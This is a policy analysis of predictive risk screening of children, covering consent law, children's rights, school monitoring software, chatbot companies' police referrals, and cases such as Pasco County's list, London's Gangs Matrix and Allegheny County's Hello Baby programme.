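Parents who don't reply to a consent letter aren't necessarily refusing. In 1989 Phyllis Ellickson and Jennifer Hawes found that most of the silent parents in their study were willing to let their children take part. Phone calls and second letters can get replies from many of these parents, though this takes staff time. Opt-out consent, which counts silence as agreement, seems acceptable for an anonymous survey. For a prediction that names the child and stays on file, the school should make the phone calls, because a parent who doesn't reply may never have opened the letter.

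### Children's rights and European data law

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) binds nearly every country, but the United States has not ratified it. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration", though not the only one. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' role in guiding the child, in keeping with the child's growing abilities. Article 12 gives a child who can form a view the right to express it in all matters affecting the child, but does not give the child a veto. Article 16 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with the child's privacy.

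Article 2 may be just as relevant, because it requires governments to protect children from discrimination or punishment based on their parents' status or activities. Suppose a father's police record raises his daughter's score. An offer of tutoring from her school wouldn't be punishment, but if the police started stopping her on the way home, she would have a good argument that she was being punished for her father's record.

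*General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*, from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, sets out how the Convention applies to digital technology. It is authoritative guidance but does not bind governments as the treaty does. Paragraph 71 requires consent to be informed and freely given "where consent is sought", so it doesn't oblige a government to seek it. Paragraph 119 deals with risk profiling in crime prevention, but it mentions only children suspected of or charged with offences, and most screened children are neither. Paragraph 75 fits them better. Under it, digital surveillance and the automated processing that goes with it should not be routine or indiscriminate, should not happen without the child's knowledge, and should come with a right to object in schools. Using a model to score every pupil every year without their knowledge would be hard to reconcile with that.

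The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which Britain keeps its own version, gives families limited power to refuse screening. Article 8 lets children consent for themselves from the age of 16, which countries may lower to 13, but it covers only online services offered directly to children. A public authority will normally rely on Article 6(1)(e), which allows it to process data for a public task without consent. Families then have rights to information (Articles 13 and 14), access (Article 15) and correction (Article 16). They can also object under Article 21, but the authority can override the objection if it has compelling grounds.

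Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, including where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A recital, which guides interpretation, adds that such decisions should not concern a child. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. Having a social worker approve every flag in ten seconds may therefore not be enough to avoid the article.

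Britain has since moved the other way with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions, provided that people can learn about them, comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The British youth justice minister has promised that no automated decisions will be made about individual children. If that promise is kept, these rules would not cover the planned programme, and a child flagged for a human to consider would have fewer specific protections than a child whose case a computer decided alone.

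### American pupil privacy law

Two American laws protect pupils' privacy, and parents hold the rights under both until the pupil turns 18. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA, 20 U.S.C. § 1232h) covers surveys on eight sensitive subjects, including psychological problems and "illegal, anti-social, self-incriminating, or demeaning behavior". According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA)* (2020), schools needed a parent's prior consent only if the survey was compulsory and the department funded it. For other surveys on these subjects, schools only had to notify parents and let them opt out.

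On 26 August 2026 the department's privacy office adopted a much broader reading. EducationCounsel (2026), an education policy consultancy, summarises the office's letter as saying that any such survey a school employee gives to pupils, including a mental health questionnaire, now counts as compulsory, whoever pays for it. The office's reason, quoted by K-12 Dive, is that pupils "commonly feel obligated to participate" when an authority figure asks. Deseret News (2026) reports that schools that don't comply risk losing federal money.

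The letter is an interpretation that courts may not accept. It already conflicts with a new Illinois law, under which schools will offer yearly mental health screening to pupils in grades 3 to 12 from 2027–28, with an option to opt out. Before the letter was issued, the conservative legal group America First Legal had argued in its *Illinois Mental Health Screening Law Letter* (2025) that the law breached the PPRA.

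The second law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA, 20 U.S.C. § 1232g), lets parents inspect school records, ask for corrections and control much of what schools disclose to outsiders. A stored risk score would usually count as a school record. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* lists exceptions to the consent requirement for certain studies, emergencies and, in some cases, the juvenile justice system. Parents can't sue a school under FERPA, but they can complain to the Department of Education.

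Neither law deals well with a model that uses only existing records. According to the department, a ten-question survey about fighting now needs a signature from every parent. Software that predicts fighting from ten years of attendance, marks and suspensions probably doesn't, because no pupil fills anything in and staff may use the school's own records for educational purposes. This gives schools that find consent forms a nuisance a reason to prefer the software. A parent could argue that the PPRA covers such software because it also mentions an "analysis" or "evaluation", but the law applies to what pupils must "submit to".

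Recent changes in American law have mostly strengthened parents' rights in disputes about gender identity. Cole and Donley's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) discusses *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), in which the Supreme Court sided with parents who objected to schools withholding information about their children's gender identity. These changes do little for a 15-year-old who wants to refuse a screening that a parent has approved.

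### The right to an open future

Some philosophers would say even a well-informed parent can't consent to everything on a child's behalf. In a 1980 essay, "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the philosopher Joel Feinberg described rights that adults hold in trust for a child. A six-year-old can't yet choose a career or a spouse, but adults can already violate the child's right to make those choices later by removing the options before the child grows up.

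Suppose a school stores a prediction that an eight-year-old boy will become violent. At 19 he applies to join the police or to work in a nursery, and somebody finds the prediction. He has done nothing wrong, but he has fewer options because his mother gave permission eleven years earlier. On Feinberg's view, she had no authority to give up those options, because they belonged to the adult he would become.

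One reply is that not screening a child also closes off choices. A boy who goes to prison at 19 has lost far more than one with an embarrassing file. If an early parenting programme would have kept him out of prison, refusing to screen him also took away choices he would have had as an adult.

Medicine has a reasonable way to decide between these arguments. American professional guidelines generally advise against testing healthy children for Huntington's disease, which appears in adulthood and has no cure, so that each person can decide later whether to know. They accept predictive testing when treatment has to begin in childhood. Under the same rule, a school could look for conduct problems that it can help with now, but could not store forecasts of adult crime that nobody intends to act on for years. Schools have even less reason to keep those forecasts than doctors have to test children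 for Huntington's, because the Huntington's test is nearly certain and a behavioural model's forecast is probably wrong.

Refusing a screen also costs the boy nothing if the school offers the parenting programme to everyone.

### What would make consent meaningful

Little is known about what families would accept. For its general comment, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child consulted 709 children in 28 countries, one of whom wanted "clarity about what really happens with my data". In a 2018 survey of nearly 300 British parents, most thought that mental health screening in primary schools would be helpful and acceptable. The parents in the Pittsburgh discussions about child protection scores were mostly hostile. These results don't conflict, because the British parents were thinking of a service for children in distress, while many in Pittsburgh had dealt with the agency that removes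 children from their families. No survey seems to have asked a representative group of families about AI predictions of their own children's offending.

A consent letter should at least give the PPV in plain numbers. The school district with 200 ten-year-olds could write: "We expect to flag 25 children. About 6 of them will later be arrested for violence and 19 will not. We will miss another 4 who will be arrested." The letter should also name everyone who will see the flag. A family must be able to refuse without losing anything, so a child who needs tutoring must be able to get it without a score.

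It is hard to decide who should see the score, because a parent who is already angry with a child may use a high score against them. The UN committee also points out that some children need privacy from their own parents. If the child is a teenager, it is probably better for a counsellor to explain the score to them first.

A right to contest the score has to cover more than factual errors, such as a brother's suspension recorded under a boy's name. A nine-year-old can't prove that he won't be violent at 19, but he or his parents can explain the facts, for instance that he missed 30 days of school because his mother was ill. Somebody needs the authority to remove the flag after hearing such an explanation. FERPA's right of correction may not allow this kind of challenge, because the US Department of Education has long held that parents can't use it to challenge a school's opinions or substantive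 decisions, and a school could describe a risk score as either.

Deletion at 18 would address much of Feinberg's worry, but current law rarely guarantees it. FERPA gives no general right to have records destroyed, and the GDPR's right to erasure in Article 17 doesn't apply where an authority needs the data for a public task. Deletion also fails if another agency has kept a copy. The one serious objection to deletion is that a school that deletes every score at 18 can never find out how many of its predictions about adult violence were wrong. The school could solve this by giving researchers a copy without names before deleting its own, under a ban like New South Wales's on singling anyone out.

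## How screening meant for support comes to serve policing

Mission creep is the use of a tool or its data for a purpose, population or recipient other than the one first announced. Besides affecting privacy, it can make the original threshold for flagging a child wrong, because the harm and benefit of a flag can depend on who receives it. In the earlier example, the right threshold rose from 10% for a health visitor to 50% for the police, although the model stayed the same. An agency that shares its existing list with a new recipient is therefore sharing flags based on a threshold chosen for a different use.

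### School monitoring software

Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. When the software finds a possible sign, it alerts school staff, sometimes after a company reviewer has read the passage. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Ten advertised automatic flagging by AI, but only six mentioned a team of people to check the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock. Two offered a crisis service whose staff could call the police at their own discretion.

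This is screening, because the software scans everybody's writing, but it looks for current danger and doesn't predict anything about adulthood. An alert also includes a passage that an adult can read and judge, whereas a risk score based on old records does not.

In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis in Lurye (2025), *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. The PPV was therefore a little over a third, counting any alert that deserved an adult's attention as a true positive. Officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If there were 50 such threats in those ten months, about one alert in 24 concerned an emergency.

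Polk County, Florida, reported far fewer alerts than Lawrence, Kansas. Its school safety programme received nearly 500 in four years, in a district with more than 100,000 pupils. Lawrence, with about 10,000 pupils, had more than a hundred times as many alerts per pupil per year. The children themselves can't differ that much, so the districts probably set the software differently or counted different things. Polk may have counted only alerts that reached a safety officer.

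The Polk alerts led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations under Florida's Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts. The published counts can't show whether the officers saw mostly real emergencies or were quick to use their powers. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember such examinations as traumatic.

Schools send some alerts to the police because the law requires it. Since 2023, Tennessee has required schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican joked in a school chat about killing Mexicans on Thursday. The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her family says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night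 in a cell. The court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". A reporting law discourages that response. A teacher who is free to choose can ask the girl what she meant, but one with a legal duty to report has good reason to call the police first, because a missed report could end the teacher's career and a needless one has almost no consequences for the teacher. The teacher's threshold for reporting therefore falls close to zero, while the pupil suffers the effects of a false alarm, including any harm done by formal processing.

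A human check may also come too late. In 2025 an AI camera system at a school in the Baltimore area mistook a bag of crisps for a possible weapon. A school officer reviewed the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police, who pointed guns at a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, and handcuffed him. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) also cites a 2025 study that found that surveillance technology was more common in large urban high schools with more poor and minority pupils, so these errors probably affect pupils unevenly.

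Companies and many educators reply that alerts have saved lives. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems told Lurye that the software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". That is plausible, since a pupil who writes about suicide at midnight may have told no adult. But an account of one rescued pupil can't show what would have happened without the software, or how many pupils in danger it missed. Companies don't disclose their false alarm rates, and The Emancipator's *Watched* (2026) reported in July that there was still little evidence that the tools work.

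Districts could provide some of that evidence by recording, for each alert, what staff found, whether an adult already knew about the problem, and whether anyone called the police. They would also need to count the pupils who harmed themselves or attacked somebody without triggering an alert. A state could then introduce the software in randomly chosen districts a year before the others and compare hospital visits for self-harm, arrests at school and involuntary examinations. The trial would have to cover many districts, because one the size of Lawrence may go years without a suicide.

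### Chatbot companies

Teenagers also confide in chatbots that no school supervises, and the companies behind them now report some users to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag conversations, which trained reviewers then read in context. The most worrying cases get a deeper investigation against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but may be notified if reviewers see signs of acute distress. OpenAI describes no separate threshold for reporting minors to the police.

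OpenAI applied a stricter standard in June 2025, when it banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, so they did not tell the police. After the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to a Canadian minister that the reporting criteria now allow for the possibility that a user never mentions a target, a weapon or a time (O'Leary, 2026). Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account.

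A looser rule also covers people who write like an attacker but would never hurt anyone. Suppose 500 of 500 million users are planning serious violence, and the automated system wrongly flags one user in a thousand. Reviewers would have to find at most 500 real cases among about 500,000 false ones.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To judge the referrals, an outsider would need to know how many users the system flagged, how many of the people referred were minors, and what the police found. OpenAI will issue a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), and could publish these figures there.

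OpenAI is also working on stricter limits on information that people could misuse for violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that these would apply whenever the company predicts that a user is under 18, even if the chats show no violent intent. The limits would flag a whole age group, but a false alarm only means a less detailed answer, so a low threshold is much easier to defend here than for a call to the police.

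Other companies have disclosed less. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported two conversations with its model Claude to police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes that the law require providers to report clear threats and that an independent body of experts decide difficult cases. The expert body is the better part of the proposal. Tennessee's experience suggests that a duty to report soon extends to threats that are far from clear.

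### Pasco County

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office drew up a list of possible future offenders from records that other agencies had collected mainly to help children. *Pasco's sheriff uses grades and abuse histories to label schoolchildren potential criminals* (Bedi and McGrory, 2020) described the method, drawing on the office's 82-page intelligence manual. The school district supplied grades, attendance and discipline records from its Early Warning System. Histories of abuse and violence at home came from the state's child welfare database, which police could search to investigate abuse and find missing children. The office added its own records of runaways, curfew violations, custody disputes, drugs and friendships.

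The system gave each child one of four labels (on track, at risk, off track or critical) in each of 16 categories. One D on a report card or three absences in a quarter was enough for an "at risk" label, as was suffering abuse, seeing violence at home or having a parent go to prison. The office listed 420 children, a little over 1% of the more than 30,000 pupils at the schools it covered. It told neither the children nor their parents, and the schools superintendent did not know the office was using school data this way.

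The sheriff's office said the list helped deputies in schools offer "mentorship" and "resources", and gave fishing trips and clothes for children in need as examples. It said the list was also meant to find children at risk of self-harm or of becoming victims. But the manual mentioned only future crime, and encouraged deputies to use their relationships with pupils to find "the seeds of criminal activity". One deputy's performance review praised him for filing nearly two dozen interview reports on at-risk children.

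As evidence, the office pointed to a 2015 study in which young people with several childhood traumas were more likely to become serious, violent offenders. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, called the associations "extremely weak" and expected that the vast majority of children identified this way would never get into serious trouble. The office does not seem to have published how many of the 420 later offended, so outsiders cannot calculate the list's PPV.

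The office ran a separate list of "prolific offenders", based on criminal histories and social networks. About one in ten people on it were teenagers. Deputies visited their homes repeatedly and cited families for long grass or missing house numbers. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes a deputy's email: "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". It was written for the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented four residents suing the sheriff. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that in 2022 a spokeswoman defended the programme as a way to connect past offenders with resources, and credited it with reducing crime.

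In December 2024, shortly before trial, the Pasco sheriff admitted that the visits had violated the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments and promised never to resume the programme. The plaintiffs received $105,000, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*.

The admissions concerned the home visits, so they did not settle whether the sheriff could use school and child welfare records to list pupils. The PASCO Coalition (2021), a group of organisations opposed to the programme, wrote that the office had access to the confidential records of more than 50,000 pupils a year. Ray and Boitey write that the school board ended the data-sharing agreement, but a Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) timeline lists a May 2021 coalition article arguing that the programme had been "amended, not ended". In 2024 the district settled with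 the US Justice Department over its discipline of disabled pupils. That agreement did not directly address the sheriff's programme, according to SPLC's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*.

### London's Gangs Matrix

European data protection law is stricter, but it did not prevent a similar list in London. The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots, to rank suspected gang members by the harm they might do. Each person was labelled red, amber or green based on police records and intelligence about violence. Amnesty International reported that in October 2017 the Matrix held 3,806 people. More than three-quarters were black, the youngest was 12, and nearly two-thirds were labelled green, the lowest risk level.

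The police shared the Matrix with councils, housing providers and other services, so being on it could affect more than how officers treated someone. In November 2018 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people whom the force had already removed. A boy stabbed by a gang could therefore be on the same list as his attacker, and could remain under suspicion even after the police had officially removed him.

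Sharing created a more immediate danger in the borough of Newham, where a council employee emailed an unredacted version with 203 names to 44 people in January 2017. Photographs of it later reached gang members through Snapchat. Some people on the list were victims of violence that year, although the Commissioner could not establish that the leak was the cause. The Commissioner fined the council £145,000.

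The mayor's office reviewed the Matrix in 2018 and reported that people tended to offend less and become victims less often after police added them to it. Police attention or offers of help may have contributed. But police usually add people when they are offending most, and their offending would often have fallen afterwards anyway, as it did among the teenagers in Suh's study.

In November 2022, after the Matrix had been in use for ten years, the force settled a legal challenge by accepting that the Matrix had breached the right to private life. The force removed more than 1,000 people in the lowest-risk group from the list and replaced the Matrix with a new system in 2024.

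### From reported families to every newborn

Allegheny County's original tool scores families only after somebody reports them. In September 2020 the county fully launched Hello Baby, a voluntary programme for new parents, and began to score newborns whose parents had not opted out. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) justifies this by noting that in half of the cases in which abuse or neglect killed or badly injured a child, nobody had ever referred the family to the agency.

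The model predicts whether a court will order a child's removal before the age of three. It relies mainly on birth records, along with child protection, homelessness and justice system data. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, tested it on 13,155 births not used in training. The base rate was about 1.8%, and the AUC was 0.93. When the county flags the 5% of babies with the highest scores, the sensitivity is 54% and the PPV about 20%. (The paper puts the labels "recall" and "precision" on the wrong figures.) In the test group, this threshold flags roughly 660 babies, of whom about 130 were later removed and 530 were not. It misses about 110 removals.

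Four in five flags are false, but a flag leads to an offer of help that the family can refuse, such as nappies, emergency rent or regular visits from a social worker. The model also identifies babies at risk better than simple rules do. Babies it flagged were 5.5 times as likely as others to die or nearly die from violence, accidents or maltreatment. Selecting the same number of families because they were poor or the mother was a teenager gave ratios of about 3. Critics quoted by TalkPoverty (2019) objected that child welfare, homelessness and jail records over-represent poor families. For a related reason, the county leaves out data from publicly funded health care, because it has no equivalent records for families with private insurance.

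The county's safeguards against drift are more detailed than in the other cases. Parents get a notice at the hospital and a postcard at home, and have two weeks to opt out. Service providers receive a list of eligible families without scores. The county promises that child protection staff will never see the scores and that nobody will report a family merely for declining help. It commissioned two ethics reviews before the launch and published its replies.

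The county's documents do not entirely agree. According to the FAQ, the county will not keep the information the algorithm generates. But in its *Response to Independent Reviews* (2020), the county plans to keep the databases permanently for research and validation, with access limited to analysts. One reviewer, Michael Veale, had recommended a binding public pledge not to expand the purposes without a clear and accountable process. The FAQ commits to this, while the formal response only refers the idea to a local task force. Without a binding pledge, the department, which also runs child protection, is accountable only to itself for this promise, and a later director could withdraw it.

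A family can come to investigators' attention without anyone looking at a score. Hello Baby staff must by law report any maltreatment they see, and the county accepts that taking part could "possibly" raise the chance of a report. An investigator who learns that a family receives the most intensive services may also guess that it had a high score, although hospitals and other partners can refer families too.

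The programme has already expanded. *Hello Baby*, Lysy's retelling of a federal report, describes how the county first reserved the top tier for families with a score of 20 and later added those with a score of 19. Each score covers a twentieth of births, so the top tier doubled from 5% to 10% of newborns. Only about 18 in every 1,000 babies are later removed from their homes, so even if the 100 with the highest scores included all 18, the PPV would be about 18%. If those 100 included 70% of removals, the PPV would be about 13%. In October 2023 the county added a second algorithm, which scores families as soon as a hospital refers them. The original two-week wait gave parents time to opt out before scoring, so immediate scoring needs a different safeguard.

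Early results are fairly encouraging. Lery and Benatar (2026), in *Hello Baby*, found that by 2023 outreach workers had reached 79% of top-tier families and enrolled 41% of those reached, or about a third of all families in the tier. Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), in *Hello Baby*, found fewer investigations and fewer confirmed cases of maltreatment than in earlier years, but no clear change in foster placements. If closer contact with families had led to many extra reports, investigations would probably have risen. But the comparison is weak because the programme started during the pandemic, which also changed how often people reported families. Allegheny County (2025) counted 3,166 active families.

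No public report seems to describe an investigator using a Hello Baby score. The county has changed whom it scores, but so far it has not sent the scores to the police or to its own investigators.

### Why uses spread

New uses are cheap once an agency has linked its records. Vaithianathan and colleagues note that their model needs no new data collection and costs very little compared with other kinds of screening. This benefits families, who don't have to answer another questionnaire. But it also means officials can add a new use without the large budget that would normally force them to explain it. The Pasco manual noted that most police departments can't find out which children have "low intelligence" or come from "broken homes", and added: "Fortunately, these records are available to us."

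Missed warnings are also more visible than false alarms. After a child dies or a pupil attacks a school, an inquiry looks for warnings that somebody missed. The foreword to the English White Paper mentions the Southport murders, and Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge. A false alarm rarely leads to an inquiry. If police visit a boy and he never hurts anyone, the officer may believe the visit worked, and the boy can't prove that he was already harmless.

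Once software flags a pupil, staff find it harder to do nothing. Suppose a school counsellor receives alerts about violence for 1,000 pupils, one of whom will carry out an attack. If the counsellor sends all 1,000 to the police, 999 families suffer a needless visit, but few of them will learn about the others. If the counsellor carefully selects 50 to send, the attacker may be among the other 950, and people will ask why the school ignored a warning from its own software. Fear of blame pushes the counsellor towards sending them all, even if that does far more harm in total.

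Sharing information with the police is clearly right in some cases. A counsellor who reads that a pupil has a gun and has set a date for an attack should call the police at once, whatever the software's stated purpose. That pupil has described a current plan, which the police can check. A forecast based on marks and family history gives them nothing to check, so they can only watch the child.

### What legal limits can prevent

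In Europe the main legal obstacle to reuse is purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, how sensitive the data are and what may happen to the person. Under this test, a school could probably share attendance records with a tutoring service, but probably could not give them to the police for a list of future offenders.

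A national law can override the compatibility test for reusing personal data where this is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, including preventing crime. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by listing purposes that automatically count as compatible, including preventing crime and safeguarding children, provided that the processing is necessary. Extra limits apply to data originally collected with consent. Purpose limitation is therefore weakest for crime prevention and safeguarding, the purposes for which screening data is most likely to be reused.

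The EU's AI Act has a more direct prohibition in Article 5(1)(d), which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The next table applies this wording to systems like those above, as if they operated in the EU, though no court has ruled on any of them.

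| System | Probable position under Article 5(1)(d) |
|---|---|
| A police list based on grades and abuse histories | Banned, if the scoring counts as AI |
| The same list with evidence of a particular crime added | May be allowed as support for a human assessment |
| A school model that predicts suspensions or conduct problems | Not covered, because neither is a criminal offence |
| A Hello Baby model | Not covered, because it predicts a child's removal |
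| An alert about a threat that a pupil has written | Probably not covered, because it responds to something the pupil did |

The first row depends on the Act's definition of AI, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Many of Pasco's labels came from such rules, for example one D or three absences. A crude list could therefore fall outside a ban that would apply to a machine-learning model, even though the list is probably less accurate.

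Police may also be able to avoid the ban by describing a list differently. If a school flags pupils for "conduct problems" and the police then use the flags to predict crime, the ban should apply to the police. But officers could keep the same names on a list of vulnerable pupils and say it is for mentoring, much as the Pasco office did.

The Act classes police systems that predict offending as high-risk if they do not rely solely on profiling, and it imposes duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments did not relax the ban on crime prediction. They added two bans, in force since 2 December 2026, which concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's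 *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

American school districts depend more on contracts. Pasco's agreement allowed the sheriff's office to use pupils' data for "official law enforcement purposes", which is broad enough to permit almost anything the police do. A useful contract would list each permitted use and user, require a log of every search, and give families a remedy if somebody breaks it. Ray and Boitey would go further and prohibit schools from making risk scores out of academic and disciplinary records, and would strictly limit what schools share with the police. Hello Baby sends providers a list without scores, which is a stronger protection than a promise of confidentiality because providers can't pass on scores they never received.

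A sunset clause ends permission on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The New South Wales waiver for linked records has one, but the state has relied on a series of such waivers, so renewal can easily become routine. The clause would be a better check if, before each renewal, the agency had to publish how many children it had flagged, how many of the flags were wrong and who had seen them. The clause should also require the agency to delete the scores and unlink the records, because it could otherwise recalculate the scores.
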